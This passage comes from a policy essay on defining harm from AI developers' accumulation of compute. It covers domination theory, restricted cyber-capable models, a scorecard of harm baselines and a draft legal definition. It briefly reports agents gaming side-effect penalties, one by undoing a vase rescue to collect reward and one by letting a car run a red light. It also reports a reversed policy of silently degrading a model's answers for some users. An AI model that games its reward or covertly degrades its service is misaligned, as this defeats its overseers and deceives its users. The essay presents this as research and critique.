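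Hamilton applies this to the algorithms behind advertising and social media. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't give away the surprise. He adjusts his behaviour even though nobody has interfered with him, but this is at most a mild case of domination because he can easily avoid the advertisements. A better example would be a start-up that drops a planned product because D might dislike it and withdraw its model.

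Marciniak treats dependence on an irreplaceable and unaccountable provider as a risk to people's rights. The clinic already has a complaint under the republican view, which goes further, because D could cut it off without explanation, even if its account works perfectly for twenty years.

The usual objection to counting unused power as a harm is that it makes wrongdoers of nearly everyone with any strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives examples: a very strong man could overpower his neighbours, a persuasive one could talk the gullible out of their savings, a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, and any group of people could gang up on any individual. If all of them dominate others, domination is a permanent part of social life and there is little point in complaining about it. By the same reasoning, every large AI developer would be guilty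 simply for being large.

One way out is the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's proposal to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. That would bring republicans close to Stead and Hobbs. But a wife whose flattery keeps her husband from losing his temper would then not count as dominated, even though hers is one of the cases republican theory was supposed to explain.

The better reply is that checks decide the matter, not size or strength. The nurse physically could infect the wound, but she would face prosecution and lose her job, so she can't do it with impunity. The same reply separates developers:

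| Situation | If power must be used to harm | If unchecked power is itself a wrong |
|---|---|---|
| D is far ahead, but customers can appeal to an outside body before D cuts them off | No harm | Little or no domination |
| D is far ahead and could cut the clinic off without giving a reason, but never does | No harm yet | Domination |
| D cuts the clinic off for criticising it | Harm | Domination |
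| A small company is the clinic's only possible supplier and has the same freedom to cut it off | No harm yet | Domination |
| A court orders D to cut the clinic off, after a fair hearing | Possibly harm | Interference without domination |

The small company in the fourth row dominates the clinic as much as D does, though D has a thousand times as many customers. D's size affects how many people it dominates and how hard it is to impose a check on it.

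Republicans are strict about what counts as a check on power. The republican theorists Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that the powerful can't reduce domination by regulating themselves. A developer's published safety policy would therefore do little to reduce domination, since the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A law is also not enough if D can afford to break it. If cutting off a troublesome customer is worth $10 million to D, and D expects a 10% chance of a $50 million fine, D still gains $5 million on average by breaking the law.

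Competition between developers is also a check, but only while they act independently. If four companies sell models of similar quality, none of them can shut the clinic out alone, but all four could do it together. Republican theorists answer that an unorganised crowd doesn't dominate anyone merely because it could in theory act as one, but a group that has worked out how to coordinate can. An antitrust exemption that let the leading developers agree on the pace of development, as Dario Amodei requested, could help them coordinate. The exemption might still be worthwhile for safety, but on this view an outside body would need the power to overrule the companies' agreement.

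Two refinements make the theory easier to apply to a lead. Thomas Wartenberg's work suggests that power can shape a relationship because someone has used it before, even on other people. An employee who has watched the boss fire colleagues may comply without being threatened. OpenAI's threat to stop supplying Cursor could have had such an effect on other companies that build on its models, although nobody has shown that it did. Dorothea Gädeke argues that a mugger with a momentary advantage doesn't necessarily dominate his victim, because domination needs lasting social structures behind it. By that standard, a developer doesn't dominate anyone just by having the best model for six weeks, but it might if its position rested on long contracts and government backing.

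Even if the republican argument succeeds, it establishes a wrong, but not necessarily a loss of welfare. A rule writer who wants to call that wrong a harm has to include freedom from unchecked power among the interests that count. The rule writer then compares a person's situation with the protection that person ought to have, a standard that resembles an entitlement baseline. That another unchecked supplier would have taken D's place doesn't matter, because the clinic would lack protection in either case.

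### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

This became a practical dispute in 2026 because Anthropic restricted public access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted public access to the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

The safety case for such restrictions depends on having time to prepare before others gain the same capabilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at the developers that spend most on compute, and will spread as training gets cheaper. In the meantime, a developer can tell governments what it has found, and defenders can use the stronger model to repair systems before attackers have a similar one.

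For example, suppose a new model can find 6,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and maintainers can repair 1,000 a month. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers can choose among thousands of unrepaired flaws, but if defenders get it six months earlier, they can fix all 6,000 first. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, so a six-month head start is plausible. It would be shorter if someone stole the model, and would help less in fields such as biotechnology, where Pilz and colleagues think attackers may have a large advantage even over defenders with better models.

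In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced models could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he objects that a handful of private companies are starting to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and what they may research. He adds that universities that produced many of the ideas behind modern AI can hardly get access to the systems built on them. He wants a publicly and privately funded research commons with enough compute to work at the frontier, though he doesn't expect it to match the largest companies' budgets.

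Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, whose open protocols let people build new products without permission. The comparison supports wide access to most models, but it is less convincing for a tool that breaks into computers, since one careless or malicious user can hurt people who never chose to take part. His argument that safety depends on outsiders finding mistakes is stronger, but it supports giving access to many independent researchers, not to everyone.

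Konwinski's most useful evidence comes from a different decision, Anthropic's adoption of a policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Researchers objected and Anthropic reversed it. For Konwinski, the problem was that the company assumed the decision was its to make. A republican would add that users can't contest a policy they don't know about. But the reversal shows that public criticism had some effect, which is evidence against the claim that Anthropic could act with complete impunity.

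To call either restriction a harm, someone who follows Stead and Hobbs would have to show that the company used its position against people. Denying a researcher access would not be enough, because that is a failure to benefit, much like the refusal to sell that Nozick permits his drug researcher. Evidence of harm might be that the company turned down hospitals because they bought software from a rival, or used the withheld capability to break into other organisations' systems. To count as the extreme case, the conduct would also have to disempower most people and last, and the restrictions alone fall far short of that.

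A republican could argue that a capability lead harms people even without misuse, but would have to show that people's important choices depend on the capability, that the company can grant or withdraw it as it likes, and that no court, regulator, contract or competitor constrains the company. The excluded researcher has a weak case because Pettit describes interference as removing, replacing or misrepresenting someone's options, and a refusal to provide something new does none of these.

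Organisations that do get access may have a stronger complaint. A hospital might have rebuilt its defences around a restricted model that the developer could withdraw next month without a reason. Its security staff might then hesitate to publish a report that embarrassed the developer. A hospital outside the programme could object instead that the developer now has a tool capable of breaking into the hospital's systems. Laws against hacking restrain the developer only if someone would detect an intrusion and trace it.

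The developer could provide the republican remedy without a public release by publishing its criteria for access, giving reasons for refusing or withdrawing it, and accepting the decisions of an outside appeal body. Hadshar suggests sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors, when wide release isn't safe. She recognises that restricting access can prevent catastrophic misuse but, if done badly, can leave a few executives or officials with powers nobody else has. An appeal body would preserve most of the safety benefit, but it would be slower than a company acting alone, and its members would need some access to what they were judging.

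### From a lead to entrenchment

A lead can persist for years without becoming entrenched. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets every developer, including the leader, get more from the same budget.

Suppose performance rises by 10 points whenever effective compute grows tenfold. A small developer spends $10 million and scores 50, while the leader spends $1 billion and scores 70. If both keep spending the same amounts, their scores rise to 60 and 80 once hardware and algorithms together become ten times as efficient, and to 70 and 90 after another tenfold improvement. The small developer has then reached the leader's original score but is still 20 points behind.

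If a task has a maximum score, the gap between developers eventually closes. If that maximum were 100 points, both developers would reach it after five tenfold improvements. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a lead at that task is now worth very little. The gap can also widen, because leaders have tended to increase their spending faster than others and may keep their best algorithms secret.

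A constant gap is therefore evidence of a lead but not of entrenchment. A leader keeping its position after losing its performance advantage would suggest entrenchment more strongly. If a rival offered an equally good model at half the price and customers still couldn't switch, something other than performance or price would be keeping them, such as incompatible software or a lack of staff who know any other system.

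Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a similarly demanding standard for humanity as a whole. They call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic way to get it back, even if they remain prosperous. Handing decisions to AI systems isn't enough, because people may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them or change the institutions that use them. This suggests looking for evidence that particular ways back have stopped working:

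- Customers and public bodies can no longer operate without the developer, and their attempts to switch have failed.
- Courts or regulators rule against the developer, and it carries on regardless.
- The developer's leaders no longer need employees who could refuse to carry out an order, because AI systems do their work.
- The government gets most of its revenue from AI companies and little from taxes on people's work.

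The last sign is the most disputed. Hadshar argues that governments now have a selfish reason to keep people healthy and productive, since workers pay taxes, and that automation could remove that reason. Strikes would also lose their force if nobody needed the strikers' labour. A commenter on her *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* points to Norway, which became rich from oil without becoming noticeably more authoritarian, but concedes that this is a single case and that oil is far from 95% of Norway's economy. Norway still needs workers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed neither.

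The other signs are easier to observe, and Hadshar's notes give a reason to watch them together. Elections, laws, independent wealth and access to reliable information all limit the powerful, and losing one makes the others easier to remove. For example, a court order against the company is harder to enforce if the government depends on the company's systems to enforce it.

A government could test its dependence on a developer before any dispute arose. It might run a tax office for a month on another supplier's model, or without AI, and record which tasks stopped and how long they took to restore. If the work resumed within days, the developer would have a lead, but the government could still stop using its model. If nobody could restart the work, the government would have found this out at a time it chose, while the developer was still willing to restore the service.

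## Whether any baseline can be fixed

The electricity monitor, the copyright judge and the AI companies each picked a baseline for the problem in front of them. A legislator who wants a single rule for all developers needs a baseline that works more widely, and it should meet five requirements:

- It gives a definite answer, so two people with the same facts reach the same result.
- Someone can measure it, using records that exist or that a regulator could collect.
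- The developer being judged doesn't set it, either by choosing it or by changing the facts behind it.
- It doesn't drift, meaning that a loss doesn't disappear just because other developers have accumulated too.
- It agrees with clear cases.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind as writing that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and that the decision belongs to society. By the same reasoning, society should also decide which baseline to use.

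### Three clear cases and a scorecard

The earlier market, with 100 units of compute and five users, illustrates the clear cases. In that market, B needs 5 units to work and would have 2 if nobody owned compute.

- **Theft.** B owns 12 units. D steals 2 of them the night before another thief would have. D has harmed B.
- **Fire.** B owns 12 units, and a fire in its own building destroys 2. D has not harmed B.
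- **Hoarding.** B owns 10 units and wants 8 more, which no other user wants. D buys 6 of the 8 and locks them in a warehouse to stop B from growing, so B ends with 12. D has harmed B.

| Baseline | Theft | Fire | Hoarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-state | Loss of 2 | Loss of 2 | Gain of 2 |
| Absence | Loss of 2 | No loss | Loss of 6 |
| Replacement | No loss | No loss | Loss of 6 |
| No-ownership | Gain of 8 | Gain of 8 | Gain of 10 |
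| Equal-share | Loss of 10 | Loss of 10 | Loss of 8 |
| Entitlement | Loss of 2 | No loss | No loss |
| Sufficiency | No harm | No harm | No harm |

The full scores are:

| Baseline | Definite answer | Measurable | Not set by the developer | No drift | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-state | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | 1 of 3 |
| Absence | Partly | Partly | No | No | 3 of 3 |
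| Replacement | No | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| No-ownership | No | No | Yes | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Equal-share | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Entitlement | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Sufficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 1 of 3 |

The prior-state baseline is easy to measure, but a developer can partly determine what counts as "before" by choosing when to buy. If the regulator resets the date after every purchase, the baseline falls along with B, but a fixed date leaves out companies founded later.

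The absence baseline works best for one purchase over a short period, as when the monitor reran an electricity auction without data centres. Nobody can do the same for ten years of a company's history. The baseline also fails when removing one developer changes nothing because the others were enough to cause the shortage.

Under the replacement baseline, D benefits from claiming that a rival was waiting for the same chips, and D probably knows its rivals' plans better than the regulator does. Each new rival makes the claim more plausible, much as each release makes the next one's marginal risk look smaller.

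The no-ownership baseline, a world in which nobody ever owned anything, is stable because no developer can change it. But it is impossible to measure, and Nozick never settled where it lies. A thief could also take most of B's chips and still leave B above this baseline.

An equal share is easy to calculate once someone has decided who is sharing. Five users would get 20 units each, but fifty would get 2. The equal-share baseline gives the right result for the theft and the hoarding only because it shows a loss whatever D does, and it counts a theft of 2 units as a loss of 10.

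A contract can state an entitlement exactly, and the amount doesn't change when others accumulate more. Where the law is unsettled, as with training on books, there is no entitlement to measure a loss against until a court sets one, so the loss can't be the reason for granting it. Developers also write many of the contracts that would set the baseline. In the hoarding case, B had no right to the 6 units unless competition law forbade D's purchase.

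A regulator can publish a sufficiency minimum and check whether B is above it. But a university that tests companies' claims about their models needs more compute as the models grow. A fixed minimum would become too low for the university, and one that rose with its needs would depend on what developers built.

The absence baseline is therefore the only one that gives the right result in all three cases, but it does poorly on everything else. The sufficiency baseline shows nearly the reverse pattern. People seem to judge the clear cases by what D changed, which nobody can observe directly. A separate test of causation would correct the results that the prior-state and equal-share baselines give for the fire, but the but-for test would itself require an estimate of what would have happened without D.

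### Side effects of AI agents

Researchers who train AI agents debated the same problem several years ago. An agent that learns from rewards may break a vase on its way across a room if its reward doesn't mention vases. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − β × distance between the actual state and a baseline state

Here β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discussed three baselines, and each gives a wrong result in some case:

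| Baseline | The actual state is compared with | Closest equivalent for developers | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Prior-state | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Absence | The agent saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back |
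| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Comparing a new model with the company's last one | An agent driving on a winding road spills coffee in the car and pays no penalty, because doing nothing would have meant a crash |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the first two cases in small simulated worlds. The agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. With the starting-state baseline, two of the three distance measures still led it to take the sushi, because a customer eating it would have changed the world permanently. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the penalty made the agent put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Stepwise inaction passed both tests. They described the car example but did not test it.

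The vase case matters less for defining harm, because a definition that counted only people's losses would not penalise the rescue. The sushi case is more relevant, since a regulator using the prior-state baseline might blame D for any fall in B's holdings, even if B had happily sold chips it no longer needed.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) describes a more serious problem with stepwise inaction. An agent driving a car speeds up on a straight road and approaches a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. If it does nothing, the car will run the light and hit the pedestrian. The impact measure penalized the agent for this when it accelerated, and would have applied the same penalty if the agent had planned to brake. Running the light is now the default, so the agent has no reason to stop. Similarly, if a developer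 signs a five-year contract for chips, each later delivery is the default under a stepwise baseline, and the developer gets no credit for cancelling one.

In the comments on that post, Vika explained that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. A definition of harm often needs both, because B may care about both what D changed and what B was owed.

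Even "doing nothing" can mean several things. If all the other drivers on a motorway did nothing from this moment on, there would be many crashes, so they benefit you greatly by continuing to drive. But they are also slowing you down, because the road would be empty if they had never left home. One participant in the debate preferred to compare drivers' behaviour with what people expected of them, which makes normal driving harmless. However, this baseline is also hypothetical, and people may disagree about what they expected. The same participant suggested that there may be no natural baseline.

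The ambiguity applies to a developer with a million customers. If it switched off its models tomorrow, hospitals that rely on them would stop working. But if it had never existed, those hospitals might be using another company's models, and someone else might own its chips.

Later work has not settled the matter. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that researchers needed a new baseline, partly because the existing ones couldn't distinguish undoing a useful result from cleaning up after a task. They also pointed out that inaction may itself be unsafe. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still used stepwise inaction as its baseline.

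*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses as its baseline the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent from the present state onward. A robot that knocks over a vase also leaves people below this baseline, but that isn't a catastrophe, so the paper adds a second reference point. This is the value of a world that develops with no relation to what people want, as if its states were drawn at random. The paper measures how bad an outcome is by how far it falls from the first value toward the second. If the two values are 100 and 20, an outcome of 96 is 5% of the way down and an outcome of 40 is 75% of the way.

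A definition of harm could use a second reference point in the same way, to distinguish a nuisance from a disaster. But the proposal is less helpful for choosing the first one, because it starts from the present. That is reasonable for an agent that hasn't been deployed yet, but less so for a leading developer that has been influencing the present for years.

### How a developer changes its own counterfactual

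A developer's purchases affect what other companies buy and how much suppliers build. Suppose a developer, D, has 30 of the 60 units of compute that exist, its rival E has 20 and B has 10. B would take any units the others left.

| What the world without D would be like | Supply | E's units | Left for B | Result for B, who has 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 60 | 20 | 40 | Loss of 30 |
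| E no longer buys extra to keep up with D | 60 | 10 | 50 | Loss of 40 |
| E buys less, and chipmakers also build less | 35 | 10 | 25 | Loss of 15 |
| Chipmakers build less, and E takes D's place | 35 | 30 | 5 | Gain of 5 |

All four rows are consistent with the same purchase records. The first row assumes that E and the chipmakers never reacted to the largest buyer in their market, although it looks neutral because it changes the least.

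Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in environments where small actions have large consequences. The world where the agent acted soon differs fundamentally from the one where it didn't, so a penalty based on the difference can't distinguish damage from ordinary change. In the table, the problem would nearly disappear if D had bought only one unit, since neither E nor the chipmakers would have noticed. The absence baseline is therefore least reliable for the largest developers, whose accumulation causes the most concern.

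A developer also affects what others try to invent. Nozick notes that once an invention is known, others are much less likely to invent it independently, because people who have heard of a device seldom try to reinvent it. Rivals might have been working on D's new capability if D hadn't been so far ahead, even if D can truthfully say that nobody else was about to build it. Expectations also affect what others do, as when memory prices rose after OpenAI made an announcement about wafers it had not bought.

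D could even shape the comparison on purpose. Before placing a large order, it might encourage a rival to bid for the same chips. The replacement baseline would then show no loss to B, because the rival was ready to buy the chips if D didn't.

Researchers can sometimes avoid these problems by using comparison groups, such as the Russian and Chinese forums in the Stack Overflow study, but few such groups remain when a company sells worldwide.

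### Fixing a baseline by decision

If the facts don't determine a baseline, a legislature can choose one. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, measured most countries' emissions against their 1990 level without treating that level as natural. Similarly, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone analyses a particular risk.

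The insurance scheme in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* fixes its default by contract. The working paper doesn't claim that the resulting charge is the only correct one, and says other ways of dividing the risk are also admissible.

It also deals with evasion by splitting purchases among subsidiaries, which would matter for compute. Suppose the total charge is $1 million for 10 units, $4 million for 20 and $9 million for 30. A company that buys 30 units in three steps of 10 pays $1 million, $3 million and $5 million, the same $9 million as for a single purchase. But three subsidiaries that each bought 10 would pay only $3 million in total. The paper therefore recommends counting companies under common control together and having rules for related parties.

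The main objection to a fixed baseline is that it rewards whoever was well placed on the chosen date. Russia could meet its Kyoto target without making any cuts because its emissions had already collapsed with the Soviet economy. A 2027 reference date for compute would protect everything that developers had accumulated by then.

Some arbitrariness is tolerable, as with the fixed term of a patent, if everyone knows the rule before acting and the people who chose it answer to voters. This reply justifies choosing one reasonable date over another, but not the head start, which a legislature would have to address separately, for example by capping total holdings.

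### Reporting several baselines

A regulator could instead calculate the result under several baselines and act only when the results agree. If B has lost compute under all three of the prior-state, absence and entitlement baselines, the finding doesn't depend on which one the regulator chooses.

But the baselines will usually disagree in the disputes that matter, so whoever chooses which ones to include can decide the outcome. Adding the no-ownership baseline would block almost every finding of harm, while using only the equal-share baseline and its close variants would lead to one in nearly every case.

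A regulator can reduce this problem by excluding baselines that give the same result whatever the developer does. Disagreement among the remaining baselines can help the regulator choose a remedy. If B is worse off compared with the absence baseline but not the replacement baseline, restraining D alone would not help B, which suggests limiting all large buyers together. If B is below the sufficiency minimum but D took nothing from it, public support for B is the better remedy. Several baselines are therefore useful in an investigation, but a court deciding whether D owes B money would still need one answer.

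### Regulating without a baseline

The legislator could also write rules that an inspector can check without comparing B with a hypothetical B in a world without the developer. A law might cap any developer's share of a region's compute at 25%, require large developers to rent out idle chips, or give customers a right of appeal before losing access.

In medicine, Sawant and Stensrud similarly propose dropping the counterfactual comparison and ranking treatments by expected utility, which avoids the cycle in their tuberculosis example.

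A critic can ask why the cap should be 25% and not 40%. To choose a number, the legislator must believe that someone is worse off above it than in some other situation. A cap therefore still requires a baseline, but the legislature chooses it instead of a court.

That is true of a cap, but the move still helps. The legislature makes the comparison once, for a whole class of cases, and rough evidence may be enough for that. A right of appeal is easier to defend, because the republican case for it doesn't require anyone to have lost compute or money. But breaking such a rule doesn't prove that anyone was harmed. A developer with 26% of the chips has broken the law, for example, but a hospital that wants compensation must still show what it lost.

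Direct rules therefore seem the best way to prevent harm, and a baseline fixed by decision the best way to compensate for it.

### A draft definition

A definition for compensation might read:

> A developer harms an organisation by accumulating compute if, in a calendar year, the developer holds a larger share of a region's computing capacity than it did on 1 January 2027 and the organisation has at least 10% less compute than its baseline. The baseline is the organisation's share on 1 January 2027 multiplied by the region's present capacity, or the amount the organisation requested and could pay for, whichever is smaller. There is no harm if the developer proves that the organisation would have had no more compute even if the developer's share had not grown. In proving this, the developer may not argue that someone else would have bought the chips.

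In an invented example, the region has 100,000 H100-equivalents on the reference date and 200,000 in 2029. D has kept its share at 20%, but then buys 20,000 chips in a single purchase.

| Slot | Draft definition | Invented purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company and all others under common control | D and its two subsidiaries |
| Accumulation | Growth in its share since the reference date | From 40,000 chips (20%) to 60,000 (30%) |
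| Person harmed | An organisation that used compute in the region on that date | B, a hospital network that had 5,000 chips |
| Interest | Access to compute | The number of chips B can use |
| Time | The calendar year | 2029 |
| Baseline | Reference share or funded request, whichever is smaller | 5% of 200,000 is 10,000, but B requested 9,000, so 9,000 |
| Actual position | What the organisation has | 6,000 |
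| Loss | Baseline minus actual position | 3,000, or 33% |

E's share has also grown since 2027, from 15% to 20%, which puts it 10,000 chips above its reference share. The draft divides the loss in proportion to each developer's excess:

D's part = B's loss × (D's excess ÷ total excess) = 3,000 × (20,000 ÷ 30,000) = 2,000 chips

To grade severity, the regulator can add a minimum as a second reference point. If B needs 5,000 chips to keep its diagnostic systems running, its baseline is 4,000 chips above that minimum. B has fallen 3,000 chips below its baseline, which is 75% of the way to the minimum.

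A plain prior-state baseline would give a different result, since B has 1,000 more chips than in 2027. The replacement baseline might show no loss if another buyer was waiting. The draft excludes both arguments in advance, but it lets D show that its money paid for chips nobody would otherwise have made, because B can't have lost those. D will often fail to prove this because the world without D is so hard to reconstruct, and the draft deliberately makes D bear that uncertainty.

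The draft meets the first four requirements reasonably well but gets the hoarding case wrong. B's baseline grows only as fast as the region's capacity, so a start-up that would have grown faster gets no protection, and neither does one founded after 2027. A duty to rent out idle chips would deal with hoarding more directly. The draft also favours developers that were already large in 2027. It covers only compute, and data and capabilities would need their own interests and units.

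Some signs would suggest that a definition like this was failing in use:

- Developers change who owns their chips on paper, but the same people still decide what the chips do.
- Every developer passes, while hospitals and universities wait longer for compute each year.
- Cases depend on whose forecast the judge believes, and the purchase records hardly matter.
- Organisations request far more compute than they could use, to raise their baselines.
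- The legislature keeps moving the reference date forward at the request of the largest developers.
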